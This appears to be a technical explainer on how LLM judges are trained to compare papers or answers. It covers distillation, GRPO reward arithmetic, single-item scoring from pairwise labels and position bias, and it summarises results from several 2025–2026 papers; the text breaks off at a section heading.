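Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, give the formula for the quantity being minimised, called the loss. They trained a judge of chatbot answers, but the formula is the standard one. For a single example it is:

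loss = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here *x* is the prompt containing the two items, and y<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer. A token to which the student assigned a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it assigned 1% adds 4.61.

The loss depends only on the probability the student assigns to the teacher's wording. A comparison that makes the same points in different words gets no credit. If the teacher chose the worse paper, the student lowers its loss by choosing that paper too.

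The verdict also has little influence on the total loss. CNPE's answers average 339 tokens, and the choice between "paper_1" and "paper_2" depends on roughly one of them. Raising the student's probability for the teacher's verdict from 50% to 90% lowers the loss by 0.59, while raising its probability for every other token from 60% to 61% lowers the loss by 5.6.

The student may be able to predict the verdict without judging the papers, because the teacher's reviews of both are already in its context and it can often tell which review is more favourable. Whatever it learns about quality has to come mainly from predicting the reviews.

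### CNPE's recipe

Zheng and colleagues used Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model with 235 billion parameters, as the teacher. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. They chose this older model to reduce the risk that it had seen the 2025 test papers in its earlier training.

The comparison prompt contains instructions to critically assess novelty, significance, clarity, methodology and practical implications, and to avoid being swayed by the authors' claims. Zheng and colleagues kept the teacher's comparisons short because they had little computing power.

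They also saved memory by training low-rank adapters instead of the whole model. The original parameters stay fixed, and training adds a small correction to some of the model's matrices (large tables of parameters). Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million parameters, but its adapter has only 128,000. The student went through the examples once, and the main training ran on two graphics processors.

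### When the teacher is wrong

Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the teacher's answers contradicted the reviewers' scores, or whether they removed those answers. If they kept them, the student was trained on arguments for the lower-scored paper. Requiring a gap of 1.5 points between the papers makes the labels more reliable, but it doesn't correct the teacher's mistakes.

Such mistakes can be common. For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues first had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the reasoning, and about 25% of its answers were wrong, mostly on the harder chat questions. They then had OpenAI's o3 correct each wrong answer, given the correct verdict. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025), which describes a judge of search results, takes a simpler approach and keeps a teacher's answer only if its final label is correct.

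Discarding wrong answers removes many of the hardest examples. Rewriting those answers keeps the examples, but a model given the correct verdict may write a justification that would not have led to it. Both methods check only the verdict, so the teacher's bad reasons for a correct choice can still end up in the training data.

### Why a warm start can help

Reinforcement learning makes the model's own rewarded answers more probable, so it can't strengthen a behaviour that the model never shows. CNPE samples eight answers per pair during this stage. If the model gives a certain kind of good answer 1% of the time, only 8% of pairs will have at least one such answer among the eight. At 20%, this rises to 83%. SFT raises these rates before reinforcement learning begins, which is why it is often called a warm start.

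A comparison judge can get half its verdicts right by guessing, but it may rarely answer in the required format or base its verdict on a careful comparison. If a strong position bias also makes the model choose the first paper almost every time, all eight answers are usually wrong when the second is better. They then earn the same reward, so training has no better answer to reinforce.

In early experiments for the Xiaohongshu search judge, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone often failed to follow the prompt's multi-step instructions. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning of a model that researches questions online improved the answers it produced early in reinforcement learning and sped up the rest of that stage.

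### Testing the two stages in CNPE

Zheng and colleagues trained versions of CNPE without supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both, and had each version rank the 634 ICLR papers. The last column averages eight measures, each as a share of the full system's result.

| Training | Spearman's rho | Pairwise accuracy | MAP@20 | Average of eight measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 0.529 | 0.245 | 58.5% |
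| SFT only | 0.327 | 0.616 | 0.230 | 77.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.287 | 0.602 | 0.332 | 75.1% |
| Both | 0.409 | 0.645 | 0.708 | 100% |

Leaving out SFT therefore costs 24.9% on average. Leaving out reinforcement learning costs 22.6%, although the paper's text gives 21.6%.

Either stage alone produces most of the improvement in Spearman's rho, and adding the other stage produces less, so their benefits partly overlap. The two single-stage versions differ by about 0.04, which is also the approximate standard error of a correlation with 634 papers, so the difference is too small to show which stage is better.

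MAP@20 shows a different pattern. SFT alone doesn't improve it, reinforcement learning alone improves it somewhat, and the two together more than double it. But this measure depends on only 20 papers and is unstable. When Zheng and colleagues combined the full system's verdicts with a slightly different version of the Bradley–Terry calculation, MAP@20 fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Excluding MAP@20, the average loss would be 21% without SFT and 16% without reinforcement learning.

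The test doesn't establish why the combination works, because the full system also had more training than either single-stage version. Longer reinforcement learning might have closed part of the gap. Zheng and colleagues don't report how well the teacher itself ranks these papers, so it's unclear how much of the teacher's judgement the student learned.

### The distillation stage in RM-R1

Training a student on a teacher's answers is also called distillation. Chen and colleagues used about 8,700 examples for this stage, roughly 12% of their training data, then applied reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs. They tested each part of the method on a 32-billion-parameter model. The figures below are percentages of correct verdicts on RewardBench.

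| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, simple prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, detailed prompt | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning, detailed prompt | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

The detailed prompt instructs the judge to write weighted criteria before comparing answers to chat questions, and to solve reasoning problems itself before looking at the answers. This prompt added 1.3 points, and distillation added only 0.6. Most of distillation's gain was on ordinary chat, where it reversed a loss that reinforcement learning had caused. Accuracy on reasoning fell by 1.1 points with distillation, although Chen and colleagues write that it helps "across all axes".

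Distillation had a clearer effect on stability. When a 14-billion-parameter model was trained by reinforcement learning alone, its answers grew steadily longer and its reward dropped sharply near the end of training. When distillation came first, the reward rose smoothly throughout.

Distillation may also improve the judge's criteria. In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and one of the two answers lists several that are not typical of it. The judge trained without distillation gave weight to relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity, and chose the longer, less accurate list. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other answer. The researchers picked this single example to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

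Much of the examples' usefulness comes from their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 examples that contained only the correct verdict. It averaged 76.6% across three benchmarks, compared with 79.2% for a model trained on the same number of examples with reasoning. Further SFT on bare verdicts from the full dataset lowered the average of the model trained with reasoning to 77.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 81.2%. Most of the advantage of reasoning over bare verdicts came from one benchmark, RMB.

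### Judges trained without a warm start

For *J1*, Whitehouse and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Llama models that already followed instructions. Trained on 22,000 pairs, their judges outperformed same-size Llama models that had learned from 800,000 reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They scored higher on all six test sets, although some differences were under one point. The DeepSeek examples taught general reasoning, so the result doesn't show that imitating comparisons would have been useless. Adding a reward for correct formatting didn't help *J1*, which suggests that the models already had little trouble with the format.

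Tong and colleagues also trained their citation judges with reinforcement learning alone. One started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as CNPE, and its position-consistent accuracy rose from 50.2% to 76.6%. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 5.3% to 61.9%, so even a very poor judge can improve without a teacher. But they had 720,341 training pairs, while CNPE has at most about 6,500, because it draws its training papers from a collection of about 13,000 and uses each in only one pair.

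*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested distillation in judges that score chatbot answers from 0 to 9. Some judges learned to imitate the reasoning of a larger teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, before reinforcement learning, while others skipped this step. The researchers concluded that access to the teacher's reasoning was essential.

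In this experiment, gpt-oss-120b supplied both the labels and the reasoning, so the students imitated the reasoning that had produced those labels. CNPE's labels come from human reviewers, whose reasons its teacher can only infer. The teacher's reasoning may therefore be less useful in CNPE.

Liu and colleagues also found that, after distillation, reinforcement learning mainly improved formatting. Between 5% and 10% of the distilled judges' answers were malformed, for example because they repeated themselves or never ended, and reinforcement learning reduced this to less than 1%. SFT therefore doesn't always fully teach the format, though this is often given as its main purpose.

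### Correcting the student's own answers

During SFT, the student always continues text written by the teacher, but when it is used, it has to continue its own. If it starts a review badly, it may reach a situation the teacher's examples never covered. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the student trains on answers it wrote itself, but a reward for the verdict doesn't show which part of the reasoning was good.

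*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines the advantages of both. The student writes a judgement, and the teacher calculates its own probability for each token. The training signal for a token is the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the natural logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher only 10%, the signal is −1.6, and training makes that token less likely in that context.

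Su and colleagues used teachers that were versions of the student's starting model, each trained with reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding or safety. Across eight benchmarks, the method raised average performance by about 5% relative to ordinary reinforcement learning on all three subjects together. It requires the teacher's token probabilities and, in this form, a teacher that splits text into the same tokens as the student. Su and colleagues didn't test it on research papers.

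### When the first stage is needed

Whether a model needs supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning depends on what it can already do and on the format of the answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). The paper reports using SFT for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but skipping it for AIME, a much harder competition, so task difficulty alone doesn't determine whether SFT is needed.

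A model that has already learned to reason by imitating another model may not need supervised fine-tuning on comparisons before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the resulting models did slightly better on average than models first fine-tuned to imitate comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse, scoring 69.2% against 73.9%, though the two starting models may also differ in other ways.

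SFT is also useful when the judge has to do something unfamiliar. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes judges that run code while evaluating answers, and finds that reinforcement learning alone often gives poor results. One version starts with SFT on about 10,000 examples from a teacher model. Another has no teacher and alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT on a selection of the model's own answers.

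A warm start is therefore easiest to justify for a small model with a few thousand labelled pairs, such as CNPE, and harder to justify for a capable model with plenty of pairs. Developers can check whether they need one by sampling several answers per pair from the untrained model. If most answers are well formed and the verdicts depend on the papers rather than their order, the model already produces answers that reinforcement learning can build on.

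## How does a comparison reward train the model?

A comparison reward makes a judge more likely to repeat answers that ended in the right verdict and less likely to repeat those that ended in the wrong one. The reward depends only on the verdict, but training applies it to every word of the answer, so it also changes the reasoning.

### One update, step by step

CNPE uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The judge first writes eight separate comparisons of the same two papers. These complete answers, called rollouts, differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A program reads the verdict in each rollout, checks it against the label and computes the reward:

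R<sub>l</sub> = γ if the verdict of rollout *l* matches the label, and 0 otherwise

Zheng and colleagues set γ, the size of the reward, to 5. They subtract the group's average reward from each rollout's own reward to get its advantage:

A<sub>l</sub> = R<sub>l</sub> − mean(R<sub>1</sub>, …, R<sub>G</sub>)

*G* is the number of rollouts, in this case eight. A positive advantage means the rollout did better than the judge typically does on this pair. Some other reinforcement learning methods train a second model to predict the typical reward, but GRPO does not.

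Training then raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. This resembles supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the judge's own answers, except that each answer has a weight, which can be negative.

Training may adjust the parameters several times using the same rollouts, so GRPO keeps track of how far each token's probability has moved:

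r<sub>l,t</sub> = π<sub>new</sub>(o<sub>l,t</sub>) / π<sub>old</sub>(o<sub>l,t</sub>)

The token at position *t* of rollout *l* is o<sub>l,t</sub>. The judge gave it probability π<sub>old</sub> when it wrote the rollout and gives it π<sub>new</sub> now, in both cases given the two papers and the preceding tokens. The ratio is 1 at first and rises above 1 as the token becomes more likely. For each pair, training tries to increase this quantity:

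(1/G) Σ<sub>l</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> min[ r<sub>l,t</sub> A<sub>l</sub> , clip(r<sub>l,t</sub>, 1 − ε<sub>low</sub>, 1 + ε<sub>high</sub>) A<sub>l</sub> ]

The sums run over all the rollouts and all their tokens. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. When a token's ratio is within the limits, both terms in the brackets are equal, and the token contributes its ratio multiplied by the advantage.

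### Six right verdicts out of eight

Suppose six of the eight rollouts choose the right paper. The rewards add up to 30, so the mean is 3.75. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 5 − 3.75 = +1.25, and each wrong one has 0 − 3.75 = −3.75. Each wrong rollout therefore gets a push three times as strong as a correct one, in the opposite direction.

Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about 2.17 here. The advantages then become +0.58 and −1.73. The table shows the advantages for other groups with and without this division.

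| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Divided: correct | Divided: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 5 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 7 of 8 | 4.375 | +0.625 | −4.375 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 6 of 8 | 3.75 | +1.25 | −3.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 8 | 2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.25 | +3.75 | −1.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

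If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the pair has no effect on the judge. This happens more often as the judge improves. If each verdict independently has a 75% chance of being right, all eight agree on about 10% of pairs. That rises to 43% when the chance is 90%, and to 66% when it is 95%. Much of the computation used to train an already good judge therefore goes to pairs that don't change it.

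The rarer outcome in a group always gets the larger advantage per rollout. This helps when only two of eight rollouts find a right answer that the judge usually misses, but it also rewards rare mistakes when the label is wrong. If six of the eight rollouts choose the better paper but the label is wrong, the two mistaken rollouts each get an advantage of +3.75.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

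Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the reward's size. If the reward were 1 instead of 5, the advantages in the six-out-of-eight example would be +0.25 and −0.75 before division, but the standard deviation would also be five times smaller, so dividing would again give +0.58 and −1.73.

CNPE leaves out the division, so its reward of 5 produces advantages five times as large as a reward of 1 would. This is similar to raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, would cancel most of this effect because it rescales adjustments by the recent size of the signal.

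Division also changes how much each pair counts. The absolute values of the advantages in the table add up to 20 for an evenly split group and 8.75 for a group with seven correct rollouts, so the lopsided group counts 44% as much, compared with 66% after division. CNPE's version, which doesn't divide, therefore gives more weight to pairs on which the judge is undecided. Zheng and colleagues give a somewhat different reason not to divide, which is that it causes a bias related to answer length when some problems are harder than others.

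Length has a more direct effect in some versions of GRPO, which divide each rollout's sum by its number of tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 400 tokens is then penalized half as much as each token in a wrong answer of 200 tokens, so training discourages long wrong answers less. CNPE's formula doesn't divide by length.

### Limits on each update

Clipping limits how much training on one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability. CNPE sets ε<sub>low</sub> to 0.2 and ε<sub>high</sub> to 0.28, so the limits on the ratio are 0.8 and 1.28. If a token had a probability of 10%, there is no further gain from raising it above 12.8% when the rollout was correct, or from lowering it below 8% when the rollout was wrong. The limits aren't absolute, because adjustments made for other tokens can still change this token's probability. If training makes only one adjustment per batch, the ratio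 is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

With equal limits of 0.2, the probability of the token in the correct rollout would have stopped rising at 12%. The higher upper limit mainly helps tokens the judge rarely uses, since a token already above 78% can't reach a ratio of 1.28. Zheng and colleagues chose the higher limit to encourage exploration, so that unusual but correct answers can become common more quickly.

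Many versions of GRPO also subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model. The penalty discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to earn rewards. Zheng and colleagues removed it to allow freer updates, so nothing in the objective keeps the judge close to the model that SFT produced. However, CNPE makes only one pass through a few thousand pairs, which limits how far the judge can drift.

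Training a judge on judgements it writes during training can work better than training it on stored ones. Whitehouse and colleagues compared *J1* with EvalPlanner, a judge trained on the same 22,000 pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses stored pairs of good and bad judgements, and makes the good one in each pair more probable relative to the bad one. On PPE, a benchmark of chatbot answers, the 8-billion-parameter *J1* scored 59.8% and EvalPlanner 54.1%. At 70 billion parameters, *J1* led by less, 69.6% to 67.9%, and EvalPlanner scored slightly higher on RewardBench.

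### Penalties and format rewards

The simplest design rewards correct verdicts, but developers can also penalise wrong verdicts or reward answers in the right format. Whitehouse and colleagues tried these variations on their 8-billion-parameter judge. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, except for JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, where they are position-consistent accuracy.

| Benchmark | Correct verdicts only | With penalty for errors | With format reward |
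|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| PPE, objective correctness | 59.2 | 59.1 | 58.3 |
| RewardBench | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| JudgeBench | 42.0 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| RM-Bench | 73.4 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| FollowBenchEval | 48.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 |

The simple reward has the highest average, but each alternative wins on one benchmark. The largest difference, 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval, amounts to 13 of 205 pairs.

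The penalty shouldn't have much effect in principle. If correct verdicts earn 1 and wrong ones −1, a group with six correct verdicts has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +0.58 and −1.73, the same as before. When there are only two possible rewards, GRPO with division produces the same advantages whatever their values. Without division, the penalty only doubles the size of the updates. Unless malformed answers earn a third value, much of the difference between the first two columns is probably chance variation between training runs.

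To reduce position bias, Whitehouse and colleagues also tested a reward that the model receives only if its verdict is right in both orders of presentation.

### Lucky guesses and good reasoning

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Training therefore makes a misreading of both abstracts more likely if the judge happens to choose the right paper, and makes an accurate description of them less likely if it chooses the wrong one. The second case may be common, since Jeong and colleagues found that judges that chose the worse answer had often already identified its faults.

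Over many pairs, the reward still tends to reinforce good reasoning. Suppose four of eight rollouts are careful comparisons that are right 80% of the time, and the other four are guesses that are right 50% of the time. With a reward of 5, a careful comparison receives 4 on average and a guess receives 2.5. Their average advantages are +0.75 and −0.75, so training gradually makes careful comparisons more likely. If a shortcut predicts the label as well as careful reading does, both receive the same average reward, and training doesn't favour careful reading.

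Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that rewarding only the verdict is a particular problem for subjective tasks. On a mathematics problem, the criterion is correctness, and the judge only has to check it carefully. On a chat question, the verdict can depend on how the judge weighs accuracy, tone and brevity, and the reward affects that weighting only indirectly. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's wording less varied, which narrows the range of criteria it tries.

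This method uses the short explanations that human annotators wrote when they labelled each pair. As in *RM-OPD*, the student generates a judgement and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Here, the teacher is the same model with the annotator's explanation added to its input. The student is never given the explanation, and there is no reward for the verdict.

The explanation matters most where the judge chooses its criteria. In 102 judgements, the passages that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the total difference between student and teacher. The explanation can affect these choices in two ways:

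- **Sharpening.** The teacher becomes more certain than the student. After reading that an answer "correctly includes" something, the teacher gave "Correctness" a 97% chance as the next criterion, while the student was undecided between several.
- **Spreading.** The teacher becomes less certain. The student gave "Originality" an 83% chance as a criterion for a story, but the annotator had stressed verifiable facts, so the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

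Hong and colleagues suspected that sharpening makes the student memorise particular words, while spreading helps it learn what the criterion means. So they ranked the positions in each judgement by how much the explanation reduced uncertainty, and trained only on the lowest 30%. The table compares this with training on every position and with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that, like CNPE's, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. All three judges have 30 billion parameters, and the figures are percentages of correct judgements.

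| Test | Dr. GRPO | All positions | Selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Factuality | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Focus | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench v2) | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Safety (RewardBench v2) | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

Learning from the explanations improved results on chat, factuality and focus, which Hong and colleagues class as subjective, but Dr. GRPO still did better on two of the other tests. Without selection, the gains and losses cancelled out. Selecting positions at random averaged 79.6%, and keeping those with the most sharpening averaged 79.2%, so the benefit doesn't come simply from training on fewer positions. The pattern was similar for a 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 76.1% with Dr. GRPO and 79.0% with selected positions.

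The researchers also had each judge pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winners with reference texts. Winners chosen by the Dr. GRPO judge beat the reference 55.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for those chosen by the judge trained on selected positions.

The Dr. GRPO judges had no access to the annotators' explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the explanations themselves rather than from how the method assigns credit. The method also depends on explanations that name the deciding criterion. Conference reviews give reasons, but each usually discusses one paper, and many of its points concern details that a judge reading only abstracts can't check.

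### Learning to score single items from pairs

A comparison reward can also train a judge that scores one item at a time, as with the pointwise version of *J1*. The label for a pair shows only which item should score higher, not what score either deserves. The judge can score each item several times, and the reward depends on how the two sets of scores compare.

For chatbot answers, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, compare each score with the average score of the other answer. The reward for a score of the better answer is:

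R<sub>i</sub> = f(s<sub>i</sub> − m) if s<sub>i</sub> > m, and 0 otherwise

Here s<sub>i</sub> is one of the scores the judge gave the better answer, and *m* is the average of its scores for the worse answer. The function *f* gives 1.2 if the gap between s<sub>i</sub> and *m* is at most 2 points and 1.4 if it is larger. For the worse answer the rule is reversed, so the judge earns a reward for a score below the better answer's average.

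Suppose the judge scores the better answer 8, 6 and 4, an average of 6, and the worse answer 6, 5 and 4, an average of 5. The better answer's scores earn rewards of 1.4, 1.2 and 0, with 0 for the 4 because it is below the worse answer's average. The worse answer's scores earn 0, 1.2 and 1.2, with 0 for the 6 because it isn't below the better answer's average. After subtracting a penalty for any malformed output, GRPO turns these rewards into advantages as usual.

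*IRPO* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward. A score for the better answer earns +1 if it is above the worse answer's median score, and a score for the worse answer earns +1 if it is below the better answer's median. Otherwise, the score earns −1. Replacing the median with the mean or a confidence interval made little difference, with average accuracies between 74.6% and 75.1% on the same benchmarks.

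*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Thinking Reward Model, which writes a list of criteria for each picture, checks them and then gives a score. A score earns a reward of 1 if it is on the right side of the other picture's average score by more than a set margin, and 0 otherwise. Bai and colleagues pool the rollouts for both pictures before subtracting the mean reward. If every score for the better picture earns the reward but some scores for the worse one don't, training still reinforces the scores for the better picture, whereas separate groups would give them an advantage of zero.

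In *Remedy-R*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) train a model to judge translations. During training, the judge reads two translations together and gives each a score from 0 to 100. The reward is zero if the scores put the translations in the wrong order. If the order is right, the reward increases as the scores get closer to those of human experts, so the judge learns from more than pairwise labels. Training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second model to predict the reward, and has no SFT stage. After training, the judge can score a single translation.

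### Why the reward shouldn't grow with the gap

Song and colleagues first tried a reward based on the Bradley–Terry model, which grew as the judge scored the better answer further above the worse one. For each score s<sub>i</sub> of the better answer, they averaged σ(s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>) over the worse answer's scores s<sub>j</sub>, where σ turns a difference into a probability. The judge learned to give almost everything a 0 or a 10. Its average accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 71.8% for the untrained model and 75.1% when the reward depended only on order.

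Bai and colleagues had the same problem with pictures. The reward always grew with the gap between two pictures' scores, even when the order was already right, so training pushed the scores towards opposite ends of the scale. Such scores are useless for separating two good pictures. A fixed reward removes the incentive to widen the gap once it exceeds the margin.

When Jian and colleagues replaced their two reward levels with a constant 1.3 for any correct order, the 8-billion-parameter judge's performance collapsed late in training. They argue that the constant reward didn't encourage more than a slight gap between the scores. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two are compatible because PaTaRM's higher reward stops growing once the gap exceeds 2 points. A small bonus for a clear gap may therefore be safe even though a reward that keeps growing with the gap isn't. But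 *IRPO* worked with a constant reward, so the collapse may also depend on the model or the training settings.

### How well single-item scoring works

The fairest baseline for PaTaRM is a conventional reward model, which learns from the same pairs through the Bradley–Terry model and outputs a number without written reasoning. The figures are the percentages of pairs that each model orders correctly.

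| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, untrained | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| 8 billion, conventional | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| 8 billion, PaTaRM | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| 14 billion parameters, untrained | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| 14 billion, conventional | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| 14 billion, PaTaRM | 87.2 | 80.3 |

The conventional model is better on RewardBench, but PaTaRM is much better on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore style and notice small differences in content. PaTaRM also writes its own criteria and has an SFT stage, so its reward isn't the only possible reason for the difference. Jian and colleagues had trained the judges to score single answers, but the judges' RewardBench accuracy rose to 87.0% and 89.7% when they were given both answers at once and asked to compare them.

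PaTaRM also tolerated wrong labels well. When Jian and colleagues flipped half of the labels at random, the conventional model fell to the level of guessing, while PaTaRM recovered after an initial drop. Labels this random don't show which answer is better, so PaTaRM was keeping abilities it already had rather than learning from the labels.

*IRPO* raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 71.8% to 75.1% when the model scored each answer once. Scoring each answer eight times raised accuracy to 78.7%, partly by breaking ties, which had affected 11.6% of pairs. A *J1* model of the same size, which compares answers directly, averages 79.8% on these benchmarks, only 1.1 points higher.

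Most of the Thinking Reward Model's improvement came before it was trained with the comparison reward. Supervised fine-tuning on about 48,000 examples raised accuracy on one set of generated images from 58.9% to 70.1%, and reinforcement learning on about 4,000 pairs added only 1.1 points. Reinforcement learning helped more with edited images, raising accuracy from 53.0% to 58.2% on one benchmark. CNPE trains only on pairs with a wide gap in quality, but Bai and colleagues included easy, medium and hard pairs so that the judge would also learn fine distinctions.

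Remedy-R learned from about 60,000 pairs in two language pairs. On a standard set of translations from 2022, its 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.4% across two measures of agreement with human experts, compared with 72.7% for a judge based on GPT-4. An earlier 9-billion-parameter model that gives scores without reasons reached 75.1%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Remedy-R gave high scores to untranslated copies of the original text, averaging 77 out of 100 when it also had a reference translation and 90 when it didn't. The largest version gave such copies less than 3.

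### What single-item scoring saves

A judge that scores items separately gives one answer per item, so 634 papers require 634 answers. Comparing every possible pair would require 200,661, and comparing the 5% of pairs that CNPE uses requires about 10,000. Scoring a paper separately also requires reading only one abstract per answer. Even with eight scores per paper, the total would be 5,072 answers, about half of CNPE's total.

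Needing fewer evaluations also helps when a judge provides rewards for training another model, because the judge has to evaluate new answers throughout training. With eight answers per prompt, Song and colleagues' judge makes eight evaluations. Their baseline judge makes 32, because it compares each answer with four others.

None of the four systems scored research papers. In the chatbot, translation and image tasks, each training pair shares a prompt or source text, so the reward doesn't directly train the judge to make a 7 on one prompt or text mean the same as a 7 on another. Papers in a single batch don't have this problem, because developers can pair any two of them and give the judge the same instructions for all. The scores would still produce ties.

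## How is the bias towards the first or second item reduced?

Developers can train the judge to depend less on the order of the two items, or have it judge every pair in both orders. In a test of several training methods, the judge still changed its verdict on more than a quarter of pairs when the items were swapped, even with the best method. Scoring each item separately avoids the problem but produces ties.

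### What accuracy in one order hides

Suppose a judge always picks the first of two papers. If developers put the papers in random order, the better one comes first about half the time, so the judge's accuracy is about 50%. If they then swap the papers in each pair and ask again, the judge is right on exactly the pairs it got wrong before. It is never right in both orders, so its position-consistent accuracy is 0%.

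A partly biased judge is harder to spot. The table compares four judges on the same 100 pairs.

| Judge | Right in one random order | Right in both orders | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first paper | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses afresh each time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Right on 70 pairs and wrong on 30, whatever the order | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Right on 40 pairs, picks the first paper on the other 60 | 70% | 40% | 60% |

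If a judge's verdict changes when the two items are swapped, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Accuracy when the order is random therefore equals the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders plus half the share whose verdict changes. The last two judges both score 70%, although one of them ignores the content of 60 pairs.

Testing a judge in only one order can be even more misleading. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B, a trained judge of chatbot answers, was right on 75.8% of one benchmark's pairs in their original order and 29.6% when the order was swapped. Its average across the two orders was 52.7%, little better than guessing.

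Swapping the order of the two answers can reveal bias that repeating the same prompt doesn't. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small models as judges, with each model always choosing the most probable next token. On 100 pairs of answers, repeating the prompt changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. On 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult answer pairs, swapping changed 32% to 50% of the verdicts. The judges' original verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping didn't change the verdict, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did.

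### Which position the judge favours

The same model can favour the first item in one prompt and the second in another. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 news articles, with no option to declare a tie. Swapping the order of the two summaries changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and article placement, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first position in both orders 52 times as often as it chose the second in both. It favoured the second position by a factor of 3.6 when the article came last.

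The summaries were all about the same length and similar in content. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they detect little difference in quality. But the summaries in flipped pairs were hardly more alike than those in other pairs, so developers can't find the pairs likely to flip just by measuring how similar two texts are.

The bias can also depend on which model wrote the items. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026), GPT-5-mini compared solutions to problems from one mathematics competition. It picked the first solution 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written the solutions, and 68% of the time when Qwen3-8B had. A correction measured on one set of items may therefore make the bias worse on another.

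### How the bias enters a ranking

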